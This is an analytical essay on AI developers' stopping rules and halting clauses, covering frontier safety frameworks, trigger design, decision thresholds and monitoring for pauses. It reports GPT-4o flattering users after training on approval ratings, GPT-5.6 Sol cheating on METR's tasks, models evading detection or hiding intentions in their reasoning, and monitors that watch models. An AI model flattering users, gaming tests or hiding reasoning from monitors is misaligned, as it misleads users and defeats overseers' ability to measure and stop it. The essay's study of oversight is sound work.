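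OpenAI begins with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a given level. If the results are unclear, the company can order a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts, attempts to misuse the model, or laboratory studies. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a high score can lead to more testing without triggering any restriction.

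The self-improvement threshold has the clearest number. In OpenAI's example, progress equal to the step from its o1 model to o3 would take four weeks. But this version of the threshold applies only after that pace has lasted several months, by which time OpenAI could have produced several generations of models. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, the superhuman research scientist, for which it gives no number.

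*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, describes the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague. It argues that AI might do great damage below the threshold by making human hackers far more effective well before it automates their work. It also describes the Critical threshold as extremely high, and says it is unclear how much evidence OpenAI would need before accepting that its safeguards against misuse were good enough.

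OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision. The same leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for them, and OpenAI specifies that the panel cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The board can therefore overrule the chief executive and insist on a stop, but a release goes ahead if the board does nothing.

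### The clause about rivals

OpenAI's framework also has an exception for competitors. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released, or is developing, a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. OpenAI sets several conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- The company must acknowledge publicly that it is making the adjustment.
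- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The last condition requires little if the rival has no safeguards, since almost any safeguards would be more protective. The first condition limits the exception more, but OpenAI also makes that assessment, and a company under pressure could argue that a second dangerous model adds little risk when one already exists.

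Even in the ordinary process, the Safety Advisory Group takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker protection because a competitor had already released a similar model, without formally using the exception or announcing the decision.

OpenAI's rule is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI has to show that a particular competitor is acting without comparable safeguards, whereas Anthropic can avoid its pause if it lacks a significant lead, however careful its competitors are.

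### OpenAI's second framework and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It roughly adopts SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, which covers far smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It also adds two risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the second of which includes being unable to shut a model down.

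The framework sorts abilities into three tiers. For biology and cybersecurity, the top tier closely matches the Critical level. OpenAI will not deploy a model until its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Unlike reaching Critical, however, reaching the top tier does not halt development.

This could matter in court, because OpenAI names this document as the one California can enforce under SB 53, and the instruction to halt is in the other document. A prosecutor could argue that both are binding, since OpenAI describes them as working together, but a company that wanted to be bound by the instruction would have included it in the enforceable document.

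The loss-of-control tiers are harder to apply than the others. A model at the second tier can reliably evade detection across several kinds of test, so a good test result is weak evidence that a model is below that tier. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, and it has set none for manipulation. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, as it later did with Astra, and this caution helps when test results are uncertain.

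OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were reaching thresholds that the company had mostly devised in 2023. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a broader approach covering training as well as release, and introduced a rule for pausing suspicious activity within 30 minutes. That rule applies only to individual runs, not to whether a model should exist.

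No replacement appears to have come out by the end of November. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in the aviation and nuclear industries.

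According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November a model had to pass a safety review before it moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The model stays at its current stage until somebody shows that it is safe enough to move, whereas under the usual capability threshold, work continues until somebody shows that the model is dangerous. However, OpenAI writes only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

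### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The other large developers have shorter halting clauses. The wordings below date from 2024 and 2025, and companies revise these documents often.

- Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, provided that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take additional precautions. A 2025 version allowed general release of a model with critical capabilities only after a corporate governance body had approved a safety case, and warned that the company's adoption of these rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.
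- Meta's framework of February 2025 required it to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and the company could not reduce the risk. For a model that gave significant help without making the scenario possible, Meta would withhold release.
- Microsoft promised in February 2025 to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce, until its methods caught up.
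- Amazon promised the same month not to deploy a model that exceeded its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Its promise concerned release and did not extend to training.
- xAI, Elon Musk's company, undertook in its 2025 framework to shut a system down temporarily if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe.

Meta's use of the word "uniquely" creates another exception based on competitors' models. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, and the strictest rule would not apply.

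### Four tests of a halting clause

A halting clause is more useful if its condition is measurable, it names the action to take and the person who decides, and the company can't simply rewrite it once it applies.

| Clause | Measurable condition? | Action named? | Who decides? | Can the company change it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | No; each company sets its own threshold | Yes: do not develop or deploy | The company | Yes, by moving its threshold |
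| Anthropic, version 2 (replaced) | Partly; described abilities | Yes: replace the model, delete its weights or pause training | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, with the board's approval |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Hardly; depends on judgements of risk and of its lead | Delay, of no fixed length | The company's leadership | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Partly; described abilities and test scores | Yes: halt further development | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse | Yes; there is also an exception for rivals |
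| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Partly; described tiers | Yes: do not deploy | As in the Preparedness Framework | Yes, but it must publish material changes within 30 days |

Most clauses are strongest in naming the action to be taken and weaker in specifying measurements. xAI is the only developer that set simple numerical limits. Its 2025 framework required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The second limit is clear, because anyone with the test could check it, but it isn't strict, because a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

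Naming a decision-maker does not guarantee that they will be free to say no. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the filing shows who can pause a release, and advises investors to test whether this authority would still hold if the company missed a revenue target.

Every company fails the last test. None has given an outsider the power to block a change. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision on releasing a model and on proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, although the board can overrule either decision. Companies need the freedom to correct rules that turn out badly, especially since a threshold from 2023 may make little sense by 2026. A firm could keep that freedom and still promise not to apply any change to a model already under review, but none of these frameworks includes such a promise.

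### Withdrawing a model already in use

All seven developers have a clause for holding back a release, although Anthropic's now depends on the company's competitive position. In the versions described here, only xAI's policy includes an outright promise to shut down a system that is already running. Anthropic's also included one until February 2026. METR's 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies reflects the same priorities, with separate headings for halting deployment plans and halting development plans but none for withdrawing a model.

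OpenAI's documents are typical. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, it will reassess a model's risk if new facts undermine its reasons for accepting that risk, and update its published report as appropriate. It also has an incident plan under which staff "mitigate and contain" harm. Any of these processes could lead OpenAI to withdraw a model, but none specifies what would require it to do so.

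The EU Code's duty to withdraw narrows this gap for its signatories, though they still judge for themselves when it applies.

The commentary on *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses fairly little concern about misuse of models offered through an API, on the grounds that small-scale abuse would probably come to light before large-scale abuse, and the developer could then withdraw the model. This depends on someone at the company recognising the abuse as serious enough and being willing to cut off paying customers, and without the missing clause, no written rule says when to do so. A company cannot take back a model once its weights are published, so the only effective stopping condition for such a model is one applied before release.

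## Turning a worry into a usable trigger

The person on duty must be able to apply a stopping rule without arguing about what it means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a score of 25% to one developer's promise to pause, and recommended tying the promise to clear thresholds "so that the decision to pause is unambiguous".

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the simplest form of trigger. A company or regulator picks a "tripwire capability", and only models that have it need extra safeguards, which avoids the expense for other models. The person on duty needs more detail than that, so a complete trigger has eight parts.

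### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI tool to decide several thousand housing claims a week, and its policy is "We will suspend the system if it becomes harmful." On a Friday evening, an official learns that the tool has wrongly refused a dozen families. She can't tell from the policy whether a dozen is unusual or whether she is allowed to act. The table shows how the agency could rewrite the policy.

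| Part | "Suspend if harmful" | Rewritten trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Harm of any kind | Eligible families lose their homes because the tool refuses their claims |
| Indicator | None | Wrong refusals among 500 decisions, picked at random, that caseworkers recheck |
| Threshold | None | 18 or more |
| Time window | None | One calendar week, with the count ready by noon on Monday |
| Action | "Suspend" | The tool stops deciding claims, and caseworkers take over |
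| Decider | Nobody named | The duty manager, or a named deputy |
| Default if nobody decides | The tool keeps running | The tool stops at 5 p.m. on Monday unless the manager has recorded a mistake in the count |
| Restart condition | None | Staff have fixed the cause, and the tool makes no more than 14 wrong refusals in 500 fresh test cases |

The vague policy has an unwritten default, which is to keep the tool running if officials disagree or the manager is on holiday.

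Choosing the indicator takes the most care, because its data must be available within the time window. To measure wrong refusals, the agency could recheck a sample, which costs more than counting successful appeals but gives an answer within days. If appeals take four months, an agency that relied on them would learn in June about a fault that began in February. The agency also needs a rule for missing data, or a busy office could avoid a stop by skipping the recheck.

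*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends monitoring safeguards as well as risks. Its "key risk indicators" include a model's capabilities and outside developments such as the growing use of language models in cybercrime. Its "key control indicators" measure whether protections are keeping the risk tolerable. For the agency, a useful control indicator would be the time caseworkers take to correct a wrong refusal, because an error corrected in three days does much less damage than one that remains after an eviction notice has expired.

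Even careful drafts leave parts out. O'Brien and colleagues offer a sample trigger for the risk that a model makes biological weapons easier to design. If there is "demonstrable evidence" that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism by similar means, the company calls an emergency meeting. It then moves everyone except safety-critical customers to an older model until it has dealt with the problem. The example includes a hazard, an indicator, an action and part of a restart condition. But it sets no deadline for the meeting and no default if the participants cannot agree, and they could spend a long time deciding what counts as demonstrable.

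### Stock-market circuit breakers

The US stock exchanges have a trigger that leaves almost nothing to argue about. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official investor guide, trading stops across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% below its previous close before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% stops trading for the rest of the day.

The 7% trigger fired four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March the index crossed that threshold one second after the market opened, according to the New York Stock Exchange's account in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021). Trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped, and reopening began exactly 15 minutes later. Nobody had to decide whether investors were panicking or whether the fall was justified before trading stopped.

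This trigger is easy to apply because it uses one agreed number, and everyone can see the index and calculate the same percentage. The exchanges also stop together, so none loses business to a rival by obeying. AI developers have no comparable index of harm, and when one developer stops, its rivals usually continue.

Finding the right number still took decades. When the exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after a crash the previous October, they set the triggers at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, which were then worth 12% and 19%. By 1997 the triggers had been raised to 350 and 550 points, but share prices had risen so much that these were falls of only 5.4% and 8.5%. That October the circuit breakers stopped the market for the first time, on a day when the Dow fell 7.2%. The exchanges later switched to percentages, but these were too high to stop trading in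 the "Flash Crash" of 2010, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* recounts. Regulators then approved the present levels. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) says the S&P 500 replaced the Dow because it had become a better measure of the whole market.

The benefits agency would repeat the 1988 mistake if it doubled its sample to 1,000 decisions and left the threshold at 18 errors. A tool working normally would then set off the trigger in about seven weeks out of ten.

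A published number may also change people's behaviour. Critics quoted in Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) argue that nervous investors sell faster as the index approaches the trigger, fearing they won't be able to sell later. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, reported in the trade magazine Global Trading, found instead that traders tended to hold back just before a halt. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the 2020 halts calmed the market without doing harm. Both findings come from bodies that represent or run exchanges. Prices did swing less after trading resumed, but nobody can observe what they would have done without a halt. The SEC made the rules permanent in March 2022, in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022).

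### OpenAI's 30-minute default

OpenAI's pause rule of August 2026 is useful mainly because it makes pausing the default. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false.

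OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so a disagreement should end in a pause. The company's safety reviews before each stage of release place the burden the same way.

However, OpenAI expects people to carry out the pause. If nobody answers the alert, nobody is there to apply the default pause, unless OpenAI has an automatic cut-off that it didn't mention. The time limit also starts only once the alert is issued, which OpenAI aims to do within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting the activity, so an hour could pass before anyone has to act. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain what staff must show before the paused activity may resume.

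The rule covers any use of tools by Astra, as well as reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company won't pass this cost on to customers, but it hasn't disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total.

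The 30-minute clock starts only if the monitoring detects something. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that models could learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning, and said the company had designed its training to make this less likely.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Whether a default like OpenAI's is sensible depends on how often alerts are real and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *C* be the harm from stopping a system that has no fault, *H* the harm from continuing to run one that does, and *p* the probability of a fault.

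If the organisation stops, it wastes *C* whenever the system is sound, which on average costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it runs on, it suffers *H* whenever the fault is real, which on average costs *p* × *H*. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or, rearranged, *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a fault would do nine times as much harm as a needless stop, the organisation should stop the system once it thinks a fault is more than 10% likely, even if it still thinks a fault is improbable. *H* should include only the harm that a stop would prevent, minus any harm the stop itself does when the fault is real.

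Doctors have used the same rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer devised for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + *benefit/harm*), where the benefit is what a sick patient gains from treatment and the harm is what a healthy one loses. If *H* is the benefit and *C* is the harm, the threshold is *C* / (*C* + *H*).

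Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice, which can happen when doctors define a disease by the event they want to prevent. The benefits agency would make this mistake if it defined a fault as "families are losing their homes", estimated the probability of that, and multiplied by that probability again when calculating *H*. Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that the threshold depends on how much weight the decision-maker gives to each kind of harm. The agency pays overtime for a needless stop, but the families suffer most of the harm from a fault. If the agency counts only its own expenses, it will set the threshold too high.

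A developer can apply similar reasoning before release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model would do harm in one test out of 100, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure, which developers can manage. If it would do harm in one test out of 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097. The calculation shows how much evidence a given tolerance for risk requires, but collecting that much evidence may be impossible.

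### Acting on a rare alert

Suppose an AI agent carries out 100,000 jobs, and one in 1,000 has a serious fault. An automated monitor catches 90% of the faults and gives a false alert on 1% of the sound jobs.

- There are 100 faulty jobs, and the monitor flags 90 of them.
- There are 99,900 sound jobs, and the monitor flags 999 of them.
- Out of 1,089 alerts, 90 are real, or about 8.3%.

A monitor that catches 90% of faults therefore raises eleven false alerts for every correct one, because sound jobs are so much more common than faulty ones. The operator may still be right to stop. If a fault is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 1/51, or about 2%, so the operator should stop the job on every alert. If a fault is only five times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%, and the operator should let the job continue. The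 two choices are equally good when a fault is 11.1 times as bad as a needless stop.

The operator in the second case could also improve the monitor. If it still caught 90% of faults but its false-alert rate fell from 1% to below about 0.45%, stopping on every alert would become worthwhile.

A quick investigation can have a similar effect. Suppose staff can clear 80% of the false alerts within half an hour and never clear a real one. About 200 false alerts remain alongside the 90 real ones, so an alert that staff cannot clear has a 31% chance of being real. That is enough to justify stopping even when a fault does only five times as much harm as a needless stop. A default like OpenAI's therefore makes more sense than stopping immediately on every alert, provided little harm can happen during the investigation.

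Pauker and Kassirer allowed for this in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) by setting two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without further tests if it is above the higher one, and tests first if it is in between. The test's reliability and risks determine how wide that middle range is.

Experiments with simulated robots show that even a low rate of false alarms can sometimes make a trigger worse than having none. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the exact state of robot-control models at many points during a task, then replayed the task from those points with different interventions, 128,340 times in all. They compared the time saved by abandoning doomed attempts with the time lost resetting the robot after false alarms. Even a hypothetical detector that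 spotted every failure immediately would save time over never intervening only if it interrupted no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded.

One of the real monitors, tuned to a false-alarm rate of about 5%, made each completed task more expensive than having no monitor. The real monitors had scored better on standard measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of them had a lower cost than never intervening. These robots failed by running out of time, so a failure wasted little more than the attempt. If a robot might crush somebody's hand, *H* would be far larger and the operator could accept many more false alarms.

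### Counting errors each week

The benefits agency has to infer a fault from a rising number of mistakes. Caseworkers recheck 500 decisions a week, and when the tool is working normally, they find errors in an average of ten, or 2%. Some weeks will have more by chance, so the agency needs a threshold high enough to allow for ordinary variation and low enough to catch a real change.

If each decision has the same independent chance of being wrong, the number of errors follows the binomial distribution. The chance of 18 or more errors in a normal week is then 1.34%. Because the agency checks 52 times a year, the chance of at least one false stop in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0134)^52, or about 50%.

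If the error rate doubles to 4%, the trigger has a 71% chance of firing each week. If the rate rises only to 3%, the chance is 25%, so the tool runs for four weeks on average before the trigger fires. The next table shows what happens when the agency moves the threshold.

| Stop at | False stop in a normal week | At least one false stop in a year | Catches a rise to 4%, per week | Catches a rise to 3%, per week |
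|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 errors | 4.7% | 92% | 85% | 43% |
| 18 errors | 1.3% | 50% | 71% | 25% |
| 20 errors | 0.3% | 15% | 53% | 12% |
| 22 errors | 0.06% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

A threshold of 22 almost eliminates false stops, but a rise to 3% would go unnoticed for about 20 weeks on average. With a threshold of 16, the agency would catch most serious faults within a week but would also stop a sound tool nearly every year.

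The agency can use the *C* / (*C* + *H*) rule to choose a threshold if it estimates how often faults occur. Suppose that in any week there is a 1-in-50 chance that the error rate has risen to 4%. A count of exactly 17 errors would then mean an 11% chance of a real fault, and a count of 18 would mean about 20%, since each extra error roughly doubles the odds. If a week of running with the fault is five times as bad as a needless stop, the agency should stop the system when the chance of a fault exceeds 17%, so the threshold is 18 errors. If the week with the fault is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to 15, and the agency has to accept about four false stops a year. If the two are equally bad, the threshold rises to 20.

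A longer time window catches small changes better. The agency could instead add up four weeks of rechecks, 2,000 decisions in all, and stop the tool at 56 errors. The chance of a false stop during the year would fall from 50% to about 11%. The chance of catching a rise in the error rate to 3% within the four weeks would be 72%, compared with 68% for four weekly checks with a threshold of 18. But if the tool suddenly began getting one claim in ten wrong, the agency might not find out until the end of the month. It could use both triggers, with a weekly threshold of 22 for sudden failures and the four-week total for slow ones. Together they would cause a false stop in at most about one year in seven.

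These figures hold only if errors are independent, and in practice errors often cluster. A new form from one large landlord might cause the tool to make a dozen mistakes at once, so false stops could be more common than the table shows. The agency should test a proposed threshold on a year or two of its own records before adopting it.

The restart condition also needs to allow for chance. A tool that has returned to a 2% error rate would meet the agency's limit of 14 errors in 500 test cases about 92% of the time, while a tool still at 4% would pass only 10% of the time. A limit of ten errors would be too strict. Ten is the average at a 2% error rate, so a recovered tool would fail about four attempts out of ten.

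### Automatic or human triggers

Every trigger so far relies on automation somewhere, but an organisation can still choose whether software or a person makes the final decision. The 2020 market halts show how a manual step can delay a shutdown. The stock exchanges automatically stopped trading. CME, a Chicago exchange for contracts based on share indexes, waited for word of each halt on a conference call, and its staff then manually stopped trading about a minute later. Across the four halts, traders bought and sold about 4,400 contracts during those gaps.

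Options exchanges could cancel about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts began, but AI developers often can't undo what has happened. O'Brien and colleagues give the examples of a model printing instructions for a new pathogen and of somebody copying a model's weights out of the company. They favour automatic restrictions in such cases, and also see automation as a way to make sure a company carries out a restriction it has promised.

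Software is unreliable when the evidence needs interpreting. For example, a monitor may flag an authorised security test because the activity looks just like an attack. People also need the power to stop a system when no trigger has fired.

People who receive too many alerts stop taking them seriously, which security staff call alert fatigue. In the example above, the monitor produced 999 false alerts and 90 real ones, and a tired engineer could easily start dismissing them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend adjusting monitoring rules regularly to reduce false alerts. After each adjustment, engineers should recheck how many real faults the monitor still catches, because the easiest way to reduce false alerts is to make the monitor less sensitive.

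A sensible approach is to automate the stop when the indicator is reliable and delay is dangerous. Otherwise, a named person should have a short deadline to decide, and the system should stop by default if they don't. Any automatic stop should leave the system in a safe state, as the EU AI Act will require of high-risk systems.

### Cheaper responses

An organisation can also justify acting sooner by choosing a milder response from the ladder described earlier. A milder response lowers *C*, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

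For the operator whose alerts were real 8.3% of the time, a full stop was not worthwhile. A fault cost five times as much as a needless stop, so the share of real alerts had to exceed a threshold of 17%. The operator might instead be able to block the agent from sending anything outside the company, at a fifth of the cost of a full stop. If the block prevented all the harm, the threshold would fall to 1/26, or about 4%, and the operator should impose the block on every alert. If it prevented only half the harm, the threshold would be about 7%, still below 8.3%.

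Data-centre operators accept frequent false alarms for this reason. *Learning Burst-Aware Early Warning Models for Capacity Stress under AI Workload Surges* (2026) describes a system that predicts when demand will strain a data centre. Its designers set the alarm threshold at a score of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that setting the system caught 91% of the dangerous surges, but nearly half of its alarms were false. The designers considered this acceptable because responses such as pausing background jobs were much less disruptive than an outage.

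The stock market also has a milder response. When the price of a single share reaches a set distance from its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes while the rest of the market continues.

Having more than one response available can also rescue cases where a single response would fail. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined 66 failed attempts by one robot model and looked for any point from which it still had a reasonable chance of success. They found such a point in 14 of them if the robot could only carry on, and in 34 if it could also let go, back away and try again. But under other conditions the same manoeuvre made recovery less likely, so a milder response needs testing as much as a shutdown does.

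The benefits agency's milder response would be to let the tool keep approving claims but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. The agency could do this at 15 errors and reserve a full stop for 22. A tool working normally would reach 15 about four times a year, costing some overtime each time, and would reach 22 in about one year out of 30. The agency would also need a deadline for the milder measure, such as a full stop after three weeks if nobody has found the cause. Otherwise managers could leave the measure in place indefinitely instead of repairing the tool.

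## Why no list of triggers is complete

The benefits agency's triggers are based on the number of wrong refusals. If the tool began printing one claimant's address in letters to another, a violent man could learn where his former wife lived while wrong refusals stayed at ten a week. The agency could add a trigger for leaked addresses, but only if somebody thought of it. Careful drafting closes some of these gaps, but others will remain.

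### Failures nobody listed

Engineers can list most of the ways a lift might fail because it does one job, but people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, so its failures are harder to list in advance. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes people turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

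O'Brien and colleagues point out that some risks appear only when a model interacts with other systems, organisations and attackers that a test can't reproduce. A model can also become more dangerous after release, even if its developer changes nothing, because outsiders find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. Building a model takes months, but these techniques can spread much faster, so even a good list may soon be out of date.

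In July 2026, after giving some of its staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI reported that the model had failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). OpenAI paused access, then restored limited access after writing new tests based on the failures and adding monitoring that follows a whole task.

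### The comparison with incomplete contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A buyer and a supplier can't foresee every event that might matter. They may foresee an event but be unable to describe it precisely, or both may see that it has happened but be unable to prove it in court. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that, because contracts have such gaps, it matters a great deal who may decide when something happens that the contract doesn't cover. They called this power the residual right of control and assigned it to the owner of the asset, so the owner of a machine decides on any use of it that the contract leaves open.

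Anyone who writes shutdown conditions faces the same three obstacles. When a model does harm in a way the list doesn't cover, residual control usually lies with the company running the model, which decides whether to keep it running and earns money from it. Whoever drafts the list should therefore also name the person who decides in cases it doesn't cover.

Stopping conditions that a developer writes for itself differ from a contract in how they are enforced. Each party to a contract can sue the other, and changing the terms normally takes the consent of both. The developer judges whether it has met its own conditions and can usually loosen them alone, while the people a failure would harm have no say.

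Gaps in a list of triggers are also probably more dangerous than gaps in an ordinary commercial contract. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that two parties may not need to describe future events if they can forecast what each outcome would be worth to them. They can agree beforehand on a procedure that rewards both for reporting truthfully afterwards. Two steel companies might manage this, since both know roughly what a late delivery costs. But an AI developer often can't forecast how bad a new model's worst failure would be, and the likely victims can't take part in any such procedure.

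### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A company can know about a hazard and still watch the wrong indicators. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other people's, and those users seemed to like it. Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had more doubts. Some worried about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, but no test before launch measured it.

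OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update because users had responded positively, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over its testers (Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*). He has a good case, but the testers' impression that the model was "slightly off" is a weak warning. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have the same impression of updates that turn out well, so outsiders can't tell how seriously it should have taken the warning.

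OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests also counted those ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would therefore do well in the tests because of the fault they needed to find, however many users took part.

OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second account added that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

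Even a test for flattery might not have stopped the launch, because it would have acted as a trigger only if failing it could block a release. The safety tests that could do so mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress.

### One model, three measurements

A numerical threshold can be just as hard to apply if the number depends on how the test is scored. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A 24-hour horizon therefore means tasks that would take a person three eight-hour working days.

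GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or uses methods the task forbids. The table shows METR's estimates under three ways of scoring those attempts, and what would follow if a developer had promised to stop at 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Does a 24-hour trigger fire? |
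|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

The first estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

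Counting cheating as failure may make the figure too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success gives a model the same credit for finding a hidden answer as for doing the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

Fixing the scoring rule in advance would stop a developer from picking the convenient figure afterwards, but it wouldn't settle this case. The interval for the lowest estimate extends to 40 hours, so even under METR's standard method the true horizon could be above 24 hours.

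METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A trigger based only on the time horizon would have excluded that evidence. A better rule would require stricter safeguards when reasonable methods give widely different results, until a better test resolves the difference.

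### When the evidence is in between

This kind of uncertainty about Astra lasted 25 days. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed that level. OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for the confirmation.

A developer that has to stop only when tests prove that a model has a dangerous capability has a reason to test less, because it won't have to stop for a capability it never finds. Requiring it to stop unless it can rule the capability out gives it a reason to test thoroughly, because weak testing then leads to more restrictions. But taken literally, this rule would require stopping far too many models, since no finite number of tests can completely rule out a capability.

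A usable trigger therefore needs a probability threshold. For example, a developer could treat a model as Critical unless its evaluators put the chance that it is Critical below 5%. That is the break-even point if missing a Critical model would be 19 times as bad as needlessly restricting a safer one. Evaluators will disagree, so the rule should also specify which estimate counts, such as the highest of three.

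More testing won't help if the definition is vague. One way for a model to be rated Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems, but the definition doesn't specify how many. The expert assessments that OpenAI described on 1 September concerned a browser and an operating system. OpenAI took the cautious view, but another company could have decided from the same results that two systems were not "many".

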